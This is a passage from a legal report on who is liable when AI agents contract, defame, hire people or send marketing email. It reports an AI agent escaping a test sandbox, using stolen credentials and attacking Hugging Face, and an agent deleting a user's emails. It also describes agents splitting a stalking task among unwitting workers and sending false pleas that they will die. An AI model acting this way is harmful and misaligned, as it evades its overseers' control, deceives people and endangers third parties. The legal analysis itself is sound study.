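Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist but doesn't specify who the other party is. It refers to the electronic agents "of the parties", which most naturally means whoever uses the program to do business. The other party is therefore Owen if he set the agent up to sell fact-checks. It could be the platform if the platform takes the payment and its terms present it as the seller. The model provider only sold computing to Owen or the platform and made no promise to Nora.

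The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template from the United Nations' trade law commission, is clearer. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But one party can't rely on a system's action if they knew or should have known that the other party couldn't reasonably have expected it. If the agent had offered Nora a $1 million guarantee on a $20 job, she probably couldn't hold Owen to it. Owen could, however, reasonably have expected that a language model might get a fact-check wrong. The Model Law has force only in countries that enact it, and the UKJT left AI contract formation out of its statement.

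The contract probably requires reasonable care rather than a perfect result. Confusing two people with the same name when one has a criminal record looks like a failure of care, so Nora should get her $20 back. She might also recover what Reeve's claim costs her, because a libel claim is an obvious consequence of a bad fact-check. However, the agent's offer or the platform's terms may cap liability at the price of the job. According to Whittaker, English law lets parties limit liability in this way, although consumer law restricts such terms.

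The best-known ruling on a promise by a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to give him the discount. It suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, held that the chatbot was part of the website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

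Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that somebody reasonably relies on, though people often cite *Moffatt* as a contract case. The decision binds no other court. The chatbot in that case was on the airline's own site, under the airline's name, while Nora's agent may have introduced itself as an independent worker and never mentioned Owen.

That difference could matter in England. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as a business's own if the business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. A clear notice that the text comes from an AI and hasn't been reviewed by anyone makes this less likely. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf. Disclosing that an agent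 is a machine may therefore protect its operator from a misrepresentation claim, but it wouldn't release Owen from a contract.

### Did the operator authorise the promise?

Operators will sometimes argue that their agent went beyond its instructions. Courts apply three rules when a human agent does this, and they might apply them to software by analogy.

A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on the principal's words or conduct. If Owen's instructions were "find customers for fact-checks at around $20", the deal with Nora is well within them. If he had told the agent only to research potential customers, he could say that he had not authorised a sale.

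Apparent authority depends on what the principal led the outsider to believe. Owen has never communicated with Nora, and an agent can't create its own apparent authority merely by claiming to have it. But Owen gave the agent a mailbox, a public profile and a way to take payment. A court could reasonably treat these as Owen's signal to customers that the agent could accept work.

A principal ratifies an unauthorised deal by accepting it afterwards. If Owen learns about the job and keeps the $20, he has probably ratified it. He normally has to know the important facts first, so it would be weaker evidence of ratification if the platform automatically converted the payment into the agent's tokens without telling him.

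If software is only an instrument, Nora may not need any of these rules, because Owen is responsible for a machine he set to make offers, just as a vending machine's owner is. This approach usually favours the customer. A human agent who exceeds their authority can be personally liable for the broken deal, but a customer can't recover anything from software.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California let *Mobley v. Workday*, an employment discrimination case, continue on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. The case is sometimes cited as proof that AI can be a legal agent, but the agent in this theory is the company that makes the software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He alleges discrimination by race, age and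 disability. In 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of a much larger group of applicants. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

The agent in *Mobley* was Workday, the company. The case is still useful to someone in Nora's position, because it suggests that a firm may be directly responsible when its software does a job that its customers used to do. But the judge was interpreting discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and no such statute covers fact-checking.

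### Who was careless?

A claimant who has no contract with the defendant usually has to prove negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused a foreseeable loss.

A program can't be careless in the ordinary sense, since it has no state of mind for a court to examine. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that the law should apply objective standards to the people and companies that design and deploy such systems. A court would consider what a reasonable person in Owen's position would have done to reduce the risk. Owen could have chosen a better model, tested the agent on common names, or required it to link each alleged conviction to a court record. He could also have required the agent to get his approval before sending any accusation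 of crime.

This works less well for wrongs that depend on what someone knew, such as fraud. Suppose the agent told Nora it had searched a court register that it never opened. For deceit, English law requires a human who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and who intended someone to rely on it. A&O Shearman explains that nobody needs to have reviewed the particular message, but a person must have been sufficiently involved in the system's objectives or deployment. If Owen told the agent to promise searches it couldn't do, he could be liable for deceit. If the model made up the search, Nora would probably have to rely on contract or negligence.

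She would find it harder to win a negligence claim against the companies behind the agent. Her loss is purely financial, and courts in both countries are reluctant to award damages for such losses against someone who promised the claimant nothing. The UKJT also thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses it couldn't foresee. The developer of a narrow application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, is more likely to owe one.

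A platform like iLands is somewhere in between, because it doesn't sell a fact-checking tool but does give agents a reason to sell services to strangers. The UKJT suggests that an application developer is more likely to take on a duty of care if it has already issued updates to address risks. So a platform that keeps repairing its agents could face more liability than one that doesn't. A&O Shearman acknowledges this perverse incentive but doubts it will have much effect, since a developer that ignores a known fault risks more claims and a worse position in court.

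The law firms' summaries emphasise different points about autonomous behaviour. According to Enyo Law, a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that its AI causes autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* similarly reports that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But A&O Shearman notes an admission in the statement that courts may struggle to hold providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. Foreseeability shouldn't be a serious obstacle for Nora, since false statements of fact are among the best-known faults of language models.

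Nora's own conduct matters too. She could have asked for the court record or telephoned Reeve. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the UKJT's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is dangerous. In the UKJT's view, a court would probably reduce that driver's damages. Nora didn't know that the report was wrong, but a publisher who prints an accusation of fraud after only one $20 check has taken an obvious risk.

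### Who published the accusation?

Reeve's main claim is for defamation, and Nora is the easiest person to sue. She published the accusation to her readers, and repeating what someone else told her is no defence. In England, Reeve would have to show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation, which the lost building contract should help to prove. In the United States, a private individual generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. Nora might argue that she took care by hiring a fact-checker, but that argument is weaker because she knew nothing about the fact-checker.

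The agent also sent the accusation to Nora, and in principle a statement to one other person is enough for defamation. The UKJT's test for Owen's liability, as Mishcon de Reya reports it, is whether he "participated in, or authorised" the publication. He is more likely to meet it if he reviewed the text beforehand or deliberately uses the agent to publish statements to the public as part of his business. A private report to one client fits neither case, so Owen's liability is uncertain under this test. Reeve could also argue that wider publication was foreseeable because the agent was checking an article.

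Under the test, a person who reviews the text counts as an editor, which gives Owen a reason not to read what his agent sends. But reading it could have prevented the mistake, and if he offers professional services, failing to check the output is likely to be negligent.

American platforms may have a defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that others provide. Courts haven't settled whether it covers text that a company's own AI system generates. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) argues that English law doesn't protect the operators and publishers of AI the way it protects companies that only host what users write.

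The closest precedent for the model provider is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a court in the state of Georgia decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled against Walters. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, didn't believe the accusation and never published it. The court also found that Walters had proved neither fault nor damage. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, notes that the claim failed on relatively conventional grounds and that the decision left important questions open.

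Reeve has a better case on several of those points. Nora believed the accusation and published it, and he lost work as a result. She may also never have seen the model provider's warnings, because she dealt only with an agent someone else had built on the model. Reeve would still have to prove that the model provider was at fault, which is hard when a customer's customer chose the task. In practice, he would probably sue Nora, and she would try to recover the money from Owen.

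### Is the agent a defective product?

Product liability can make a company pay for damage caused by a defective product, even if the company took reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

In the European Union, a new directive extends product liability to software, including cloud services. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products marketed after that date. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A court can presume that a product was defective if, for instance, the company fails to disclose evidence. This could help a claimant who has no access to an agent's logs.

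But the directive wouldn't help Nora or Reeve much. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used professionally, and only individuals can claim. It doesn't cover a publisher's legal bills or harm to a builder's reputation. Reeve might have an argument if the accusation had caused him a medically recognised psychological illness, but that would be a new use of the law. The product would be the AI system that generated the fact-check, not the fact-check itself, because the directive excludes mere information.

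The directive would be more useful to someone whose personal files an agent had destroyed, as happened when an OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's emails. But it excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion might protect the people who write a program like OpenClaw, though a company that builds such a program into a commercial product can still be liable.

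England still has the older rule, under which the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its paper *Product liability* provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products however they reach the customer. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

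One of the proposals addresses the difficulty of finding out why an AI system failed. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* says that when the evidence is exceptionally difficult, the company could either accept the alleged defect and pay damages starting at 50%, or try to prove that the product wasn't defective. The Commission would also let claimants who can't identify a British producer or importer sue some online marketplaces. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) says this would reach more marketplaces than the EU directive does. But the Commission's list of recoverable losses doesn't include damage to reputation, so Reeve would still need defamation law.

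### California bars "the AI did it"

Under *California AB 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law removes this defence but does not create a new kind of claim.

The statute's wording covers the model provider, the platform and Owen. It may also cover Nora, if paying for an agent's report counts as using AI. None of them could defend a claim in California by arguing that no human chose to accuse Reeve. Air Canada tried this argument in *Moffatt*, and a court might well have rejected it even without the statute.

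Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. Nora and Reeve still have to prove every part of their claims, and the law expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability or blame other people. Owen can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but he can argue that nobody could have expected it to do what it did, and much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same. He can also argue that Nora should have checked.

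### When the agent does the hiring

On a website called RentAHuman, AI agents post tasks, choose people to do them, and pay those people. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a JURIST commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up, cites the platform's claim that more than 776,000 people had joined. The tasks include checking whether a shop exists, holding up a sign for a photograph, and finding and watering a thirsty tree.

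Suppose Owen's agent had used the site to offer Marek $15 to visit a courthouse and look up Reeve's supposed conviction, and Marek had done the work but nobody had paid him.

The JURIST commentary leaves open whether the other party is the developer, the account holder or the platform. The law on electronic agents suggests that in most cases it is the person who uses the agent to do business, so Owen owes Marek the $15, just as he would owe Nora a refund. The platform may owe the $15 instead if it has already collected the money or if its terms promise that it will pay. The commentary found that payments run through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so there should at least be a named account holder.

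Whether Marek is an employee, with rights such as a minimum wage, is a separate issue that usually depends heavily on how closely the work is controlled. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work closely. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion for similar drivers in January 2026. The commentary argues that a machine's very exact instructions strengthen the case for employment.

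One errand is unlikely to make Marek an employee, though, since customers give plumbers and couriers exact instructions without employing them. The argument for employment would be stronger if he worked for Owen's agent every day under its constant direction. Owen would then be the most likely employer, because the agent's control over Marek is Owen's control. If RentAHuman set the prices, ranked the workers and punished them for refusing jobs, it might be the employer, or share that role with Owen. The agent can't be the employer because it isn't a legal person.

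Tasks like these can also add up to a crime. In the commentary's example, someone tells an agent to find out everything about a woman's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when she leaves a building, another to photograph an address she visits, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. None of the workers knows about the others, but together they have helped someone stalk her.

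The workers are probably innocent, because most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness. A worker who saw the pattern and carried on would be at greater legal risk. The way the agent divided up the work doesn't protect the person who gave the order. Criminal law has long treated someone who uses unsuspecting people to commit a crime as guilty of it. If he meant to stalk her, he could be guilty even though he never went near her. The police would still have to identify him and prove what he intended.

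It is harder to find anyone guilty if the operator gave the agent a lawful goal and the agent came up with the criminal plan. Owen might ask only for a thorough profile of a builder, and his agent might hire people to watch the builder's home. The workers don't know the plan, and Owen never intended it. He could be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness if he knew about the risk and ignored it. Otherwise there may be no guilty person, although the victim could still sue Owen for negligence. The commentary is persuasive on this point because earlier tools didn't routinely generate instructions that their users hadn't foreseen.

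### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 may clarify how far a developer is responsible for its agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI has said its AI escaped from an isolated test environment, used stolen credentials, and exploited an unknown security flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers.

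*California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 31-page complaint against two OpenAI entities. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights or safety. It alleges that OpenAI used an insecure environment to test models it knew were dangerous, failed to notice when hundreds of agents broke out, and misled the public about its monitoring. OpenAI doesn't deny that the attack happened, but no court has ruled on the state's allegations that the company was at fault.

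The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had publicly reported only 27 of these. The state's press release describes them as at least 80 "cyber incidents", but Rijo points out that the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders.

In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The point about other labs is relevant to whether the state is treating OpenAI fairly, but it is a weak defence on foreseeability, because a known problem is easier to foresee.

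Foreseeability is likely to be central to the case. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has described it as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). AB 316 limits a developer's ability to use that lack of human direction as a defence, although a court might have to decide whether the statute applies when the state sues on the public's behalf.

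California is asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, for the profits from the allegedly risky practices, and for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court instead counted the people allegedly misled. Either way, the court orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

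A victory for the state would not make OpenAI responsible for everything agents do with its models. OpenAI was running the Hugging Face agents itself, so it was their operator as well as the model provider. Nora's agent belongs to Owen, and the model provider may never have heard of him. The case could still help people in Reeve's position if it produced evidence of what developers know about their models' behaviour, because developers would then find it harder to call similar behaviour unforeseeable.

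### Is existing law enough?

The UKJT says existing law is adequate, at least for private claims in England. It argues that courts have repeatedly applied contract and negligence to new technology, and that AI's opacity is no worse than problems of proof they already handle. For example, if a defendant failed to keep records, a court can draw conclusions in the claimant's favour. Judges can also adapt the law case by case, while a statute written for today's agents might soon be out of date. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later dropped it.

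The Law Commission has been less confident. It warned in a 2025 discussion paper of "liability gaps", where no person is liable for harm that an AI system causes, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). It added that uncertainty could make AI risks harder to insure. The Commission also assumes that judges can't fix everything, since its product liability proposals would require Parliament to change the Consumer Protection Act.

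The UKJT likens the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who isn't responsible for customers' violent crimes despite knowing that some will commit them. A&O Shearman doubts this comparison because misuse of a powerful AI model could do much more serious and widespread harm. The firm still expects successful claims against developers for such misuse to be very rare, because English courts are reluctant to impose a duty towards an unlimited group of people.

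The UKJT has the better argument about ordinary commercial work. Nora has a contract claim against Owen and Reeve has a defamation claim against Nora. Neither claim needs a new theory of machine responsibility. The critics are more convincing about crimes that no human intended, and about harm to people who have no contract to sue under and whose losses product liability doesn't cover.

Filing a small claim in California would cost Nora at least $30, which is more than the $20 at stake. She could recover the fee if she won, but she would first need Owen's name and address, and so far she has only dealt with his agent.

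## Which rules on spam and disclosure apply to an agent's email?

Nora's claim against Owen depends on how badly his agent did the work, but an agent's email can break the law even if nobody replies to it. Most rich countries regulate advertising by email. Since August 2026 the European Union has also required many AI systems to disclose that they are AI.

Whether Razzlo's $20 offer to Jay was legal depends heavily on where Jay lives. American law lets a business email a stranger until the stranger objects, while many other countries require some form of consent first.

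### Does American spam law cover the offer?

The federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 (U.S. Code, *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing*, 2022) covers any email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, explains in its guide for businesses that the Act isn't limited to bulk mail and makes no exception for mail between businesses. The Act therefore covers Razzlo's offer, even if Jay was the only person who got it.

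Leo Ashford's email to Smith is harder to classify because it combined a free correction with a sales pitch. Its subject line, which Tedium quotes, was "Your 404 page repeats a myth I busted (receipts inside)", and could easily have come from a reader. Under the FTC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a mixed message is commercial if a reasonable recipient would expect an advertisement from the subject line, or would conclude from the body that the main purpose is to sell. The position and length of the sales content both matter. Putting the correction first helps the sender, but a court might well treat the correction as a free sample and the whole email as an advertisement.

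### Who sent it?

Most of the Act's duties fall on anyone who "initiates" a commercial email, which means originating or transmitting it, or intentionally paying or inducing another person to send it for them. Several people can initiate the same email. An initiator is also the "sender" if the email promotes their own product, service or website.

PawLogic's systems sent the iLands emails from the company's own domain. The Act exempts "routine conveyance", so an ordinary mail provider isn't responsible for its customers' advertisements. But the exemption applies only when "another person has identified the recipients or provided the recipient addresses". Razzlo found Jay, but Razzlo is software, not a person. If Razzlo's user didn't choose Jay either, nobody outside PawLogic identified him. Tang's assurance that there was no "human orchestration" behind the emails makes it harder for PawLogic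 to argue that it only carried them. No court seems to have considered this reading of the exemption, but it follows the wording closely.

The user who created Razzlo probably initiated the email if they told it to find customers by writing to people. A user who only described a curious, hard-working character has a better defence, because they didn't intentionally get anyone to send anything. The model provider has the weakest connection to the email, since it generated text for PawLogic's software and sent no mail.

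It is less clear who the sender is. If Razzlo's user is selling the research brief, the user is the sender. But PawLogic could also be promoting its own service, because an agent's earnings can pay for tokens that PawLogic supplies, and the last line of Razzlo's email named iLands. With a home-made agent, the operator is normally both initiator and sender.

A recipient's refusal binds only the sender and those acting for it, so it matters who counts as the sender. If every iLands user is a separate sender, Sebo could refuse further mail from one agent and all the others could still write to him. If PawLogic is the sender, one refusal could cover all the agents.

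### What the email must contain

The Act requires truthful routing information and an honest subject line. The email must also make clear that it is an advertisement, explain how to opt out of further email, and give the sender's valid physical postal address. The FTC accepts a registered post office box, so an operator who works from home doesn't have to publish a home address. If Razzlo's email contained no postal address, it broke the address requirement.

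The opt-out method must work for at least 30 days after the email is sent, and the sender must honor a request within 10 business days. The method can be an unsubscribe link, which iLands added only after complaints in September, or a working reply address, if the email clearly explains that people can use it to opt out. The 30-day requirement could be a problem for short-lived agents. If Tenner had advertised a service by email during its 24 hours, its operator would have had to keep a mailbox open for another month.

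The Act doesn't require an email to disclose that an AI wrote it. An invented human name in the "from" line probably doesn't break the law by itself, because the iLands.app domain beside it points to a company that sent the message. Relaying mail through another computer to disguise its origin is illegal. The agent agentatwork used a relay but explained this at the top of its email, so it could hardly have been trying to hide it.

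Copying an address from a website isn't unlawful by itself under the Act. Copying becomes an aggravated violation if the email is already unlawful and the website had posted a notice that it wouldn't share addresses for marketing. The same applies to using software to generate addresses from many combinations of names and letters. The AI Village agents invented most of the addresses they wrote to. An agent that did this on a large scale while selling something could expose its operator to triple damages.

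### Penalties without a right to sue

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per email (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). It would normally have risen with inflation in 2026, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the old amounts because a government shutdown had prevented collection of the necessary price data.

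The maximum penalty for the 40 or so emails to Sebo would be more than $2.1 million if all of them were commercial and broke the Act. In practice, the FTC collects far less than the maximum for mass mailings. According to Adaptive Security, a security vendor, the record CAN-SPAM penalty is $2.95 million, against Verkada in 2024, which is about the maximum for 56 emails.

Smith may be right that the emails he received broke American spam law, but that law lets only government agencies and internet access providers sue over them. A state can seek up to $250 per message, capped at $2 million, and a provider can seek up to $25 per message for most violations, capped at $1 million. A court can triple those caps. For a missing postal address or opt-out notice, states and providers must show a pattern of violations.

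A state seeking damages must also prove that the defendant knew what was happening, or that the circumstances made it obvious. An operator who was asleep when an agent wrote to Jay might use this as a defence. The defence would be weak for PawLogic for any emails sent after Tang's public apology.

Recipients have better prospects under some state laws. CAN-SPAM overrides most state rules on commercial email but leaves those against falsehood and deception in place. Kelley Drye's *Ad Law News and Views* (2026) reports that Costco agreed to pay $14 million to settle a lawsuit over subject lines, and that similar litigation has reached Indiana. An agent that falsely claims a recipient's website has an error to get them to open an email could expose its operator to the same kind of lawsuit.

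### Countries that require consent

In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 generally bans marketing email to individuals who haven't agreed to receive it. The main exception is for a seller's existing customers, and Jay wasn't one. If he were a freelancer in the EU, Razzlo's email would normally be unlawful, even if it was polite and relevant. Member states have more freedom over marketing email to companies. Germany generally requires consent for that too, while France allows pitches relevant to the recipient's job if the recipient can easily refuse them.

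The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) require consent for marketing email to individuals, including sole traders, but not to companies and similar bodies. Which rule applies depends on who subscribes to the email service. If Pip wrote to Shevlin at his Cambridge address, the subscriber was probably the university, in which case Pip didn't need his consent under PECR. The same email to a self-employed philosopher would have required consent. Legislation passed in 2025 raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

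Canada's anti-spam law (CASL) covers a message if even one of its purposes is to encourage commercial activity, so the free correction wouldn't exempt Leo Ashford's email. CASL also requires consent, but a business can treat consent as implied if the recipient has conspicuously published their address without saying they don't want marketing, and the message is relevant to their work. Razzlo's brief on rival database programs could well pass this test. The email would still need to identify the sender and include contact details and a way to unsubscribe. Penalties go up to C$10 million for a company and C$1 million for an individual.

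A single email can break Australia's Spam Act 2003, though the Act has a similar exception for published work addresses. Toby Walsh works at an Australian university, and an agent might lawfully have offered him something useful for AI research. But it is hard to see how a $20 portrait was relevant to his job.

The Canadian and Australian exceptions favour agents that research their recipients carefully. In Europe, that research creates a legal problem of its own.

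### Collecting a researcher's details

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person even if it is public. If an iLands agent reads a Dutch philosopher's papers, finds her university address, and saves a note that she might pay for an essay on machine minds, all of this information is personal data. The responsible party is the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, which could be PawLogic, the agent's user, or both. The GDPR also covers controllers outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it. It exempts purely personal activities, but a user whose agent sells services to strangers would probably struggle to rely on that exemption.

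The controller needs a lawful basis for collecting the data. The philosopher hasn't consented, so the controller would probably rely on "legitimate interests". This basis requires a genuine purpose, a need for the data, and a judgement that the person's interests don't outweigh the purpose. Under the GDPR's preamble, direct marketing can be a legitimate interest. The philosopher published her address so that people could write to her about her work, and one relevant offer intrudes very little. Forty emails from agents on the same platform are harder to justify. Where the ePrivacy rules require consent to send the email, legitimate interests can't replace that consent.

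A controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must tell that person who it is, why it has the data, where it got the data, and what rights they have. If it uses the data to contact them, it must give this information no later than the first message. A compliment about one of the person's papers reveals part of the source but very little of the other required information.

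The philosopher also has an absolute right to object to direct marketing. If PawLogic is the controller, her objection would bind the company, so none of its agents could use her data to sell her anything. That would achieve much of what Sebo wanted from cross-agent deduplication. PawLogic also plans to train models on how people respond to agents, and it would have to justify that use of her data separately.

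### Must an agent disclose that it is a machine?

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, didn't delay it. Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) explains that the package only gave systems already on the EU market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to mark the content they generate in a form that software can read. iLands opened to the public on 27 July, so it may have qualified for the later deadline.

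The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 in July. According to Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it must build in disclosure for every situation where contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators will probably follow them. Fines for breaching Article 50 go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

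iLands agents often meet the first requirement. Tangermann reported that the emails to Futurism admitted in the subject line that they came from an AI agent. Elif, by contrast, revealed this to Danjou only after he had replied. Article 50 didn't yet apply, but that would now be too late, since National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026) says people must be told by the first interaction. The second requirement is harder for agents to meet. Razzlo's email, for example, didn't name its user.

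It is uncertain whether a cold email counts as an interaction. According to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines described direct interaction as typically happening in real time or close to it, and excluded people who merely receive an AI's output. A single email fits that description poorly, though an exchange with an agent that answers within minutes fits it much better. The final guidelines' attention to agents suggests a broader reading, but the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

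The duty falls mainly on PawLogic, which provides the system, rather than on an iLands user. Someone who builds their own agent could also be a provider, and free and open-source software isn't exempt from Article 50, according to Mondaq. Companies outside the EU are covered if people in the EU use their system's output, though unforeseeable use alone shouldn't be enough, according to the National Law Review. By October, PawLogic's agents had written to people in several countries, so the company could hardly claim it hadn't foreseen European recipients.

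California's bot law, SB 1001, has been in force since 2019 but is much narrower. It bans using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The user must also intend to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who never thought about disclosure lacks that intent, and one who clearly discloses that the agent is a bot isn't liable. SB 1001 also defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or app, so it may not cover private email.

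Later state laws depend less on intent. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose this when someone clearly asks, which resembles Tenner's rule about never claiming to be human. Maine's 2025 law requires a business to give clear notice if its AI chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Maine's approach suits agents better, because a model can write a misleading email without being told to mislead. But it protects consumers, and Jay received Razzlo's offer as the maker of a commercial product.

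California passed more AI laws in 2026, but the ones described in Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) mostly address other problems, such as companion chatbots that children use and the removal of digital watermarks.

### Could a plea for money be deceptive?

The FTC can also act against deceptive business practices in general, under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. The agency judges the "net impression", so an accurate disclosure elsewhere doesn't necessarily fix a misleading offer. Mondaq's *FTC Continues Crackdown On Subscription Businesses* (2026) describes a June complaint that applied this test to a customer's whole path through a website, including the quizzes before the payment page.

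If an agent says it will die tonight when it has two months of credit left, it is making a false claim that could easily affect whether someone pays. A plea that only omits that the agent's memory would survive, or that its user could add credit, is a harder case. But under the net impression test, a reader who gave $20 to prevent a permanent loss would have a reasonable complaint.

The childlike picture on Yun's profile makes a weaker case for deception. Yun's email stated that it came from an AI agent, so a reasonable reader was unlikely to think a real child was in danger. Emotional pressure isn't necessarily deception. The case would be stronger if an agent with such a picture hid that it was an AI or claimed that a child depended on the money.

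The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has an outright ban on explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy, and the UK has the same ban. These pleas come close to that, but an agent isn't a trader, and neither PawLogic nor the user loses a livelihood when one agent goes dormant. A court would have to decide whether the ban covers a seller that attributes the hardship to its software. The directive also protects only people acting outside their work, which excludes most of the journalists and academics who got these emails.

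The user may not be the only one responsible for a deceptive plea, because the FTC sometimes pursues companies that give others the means to deceive. Mondaq's *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026) contrasts the FTC's treatment of two marketing firms and Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. The FTC penalised the firms for writing misleading sales material for a reseller, but reversed its earlier action against Rytr. A model provider looks more like Rytr. PawLogic is harder to place because it supplies a writing tool but also designed the token shortage that the agents write about.

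### What the rules miss

Many of the emails weren't sales pitches. Some agents asked Sebo about AI and embodiment, and another asked Barnett for research data. CAN-SPAM doesn't cover such messages, and it probably doesn't cover a plain request for a donation, because that promotes no product. British law may cover donation requests, since the regulator there treats fundraising as direct marketing. The GDPR can apply whatever the email asks for, because it regulates the use of personal data.

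Spam laws are also designed for a single sender who won't stop. Opting out works well against a shop that emails you every day, but it helps much less when thousands of agents each write once. If the law treats each iLands user as a separate sender, each can send Sebo a lawful first email. In 2003 Congress authorised the FTC to create a national do-not-email registry, which would have let him refuse them all in advance. The FTC advised against it the following year, partly because spammers could use the list to find working addresses.

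An agent's operator can live in one country, rent a server in another and email people in a third. Canadian and Australian law can cover mail that reaches people in those countries, but collecting a fine from a hobbyist overseas can be difficult. Congress acknowledged in the CAN-SPAM Act that federal legislation alone couldn't solve the spam problem, and called for technical measures and cooperation with other countries.

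As of late November 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a case over email sent by an AI agent, and no formal complaint to a regulator seems to be public. Sebo and Smith complained publicly, and Sebo got an apology. The lack of cases doesn't mean the emails were lawful, because iLands had been open for less than four months, investigations usually take longer, and regulators have more serious cases to pursue than one over a $20 research brief.

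## How can an agent and the person behind it be identified?

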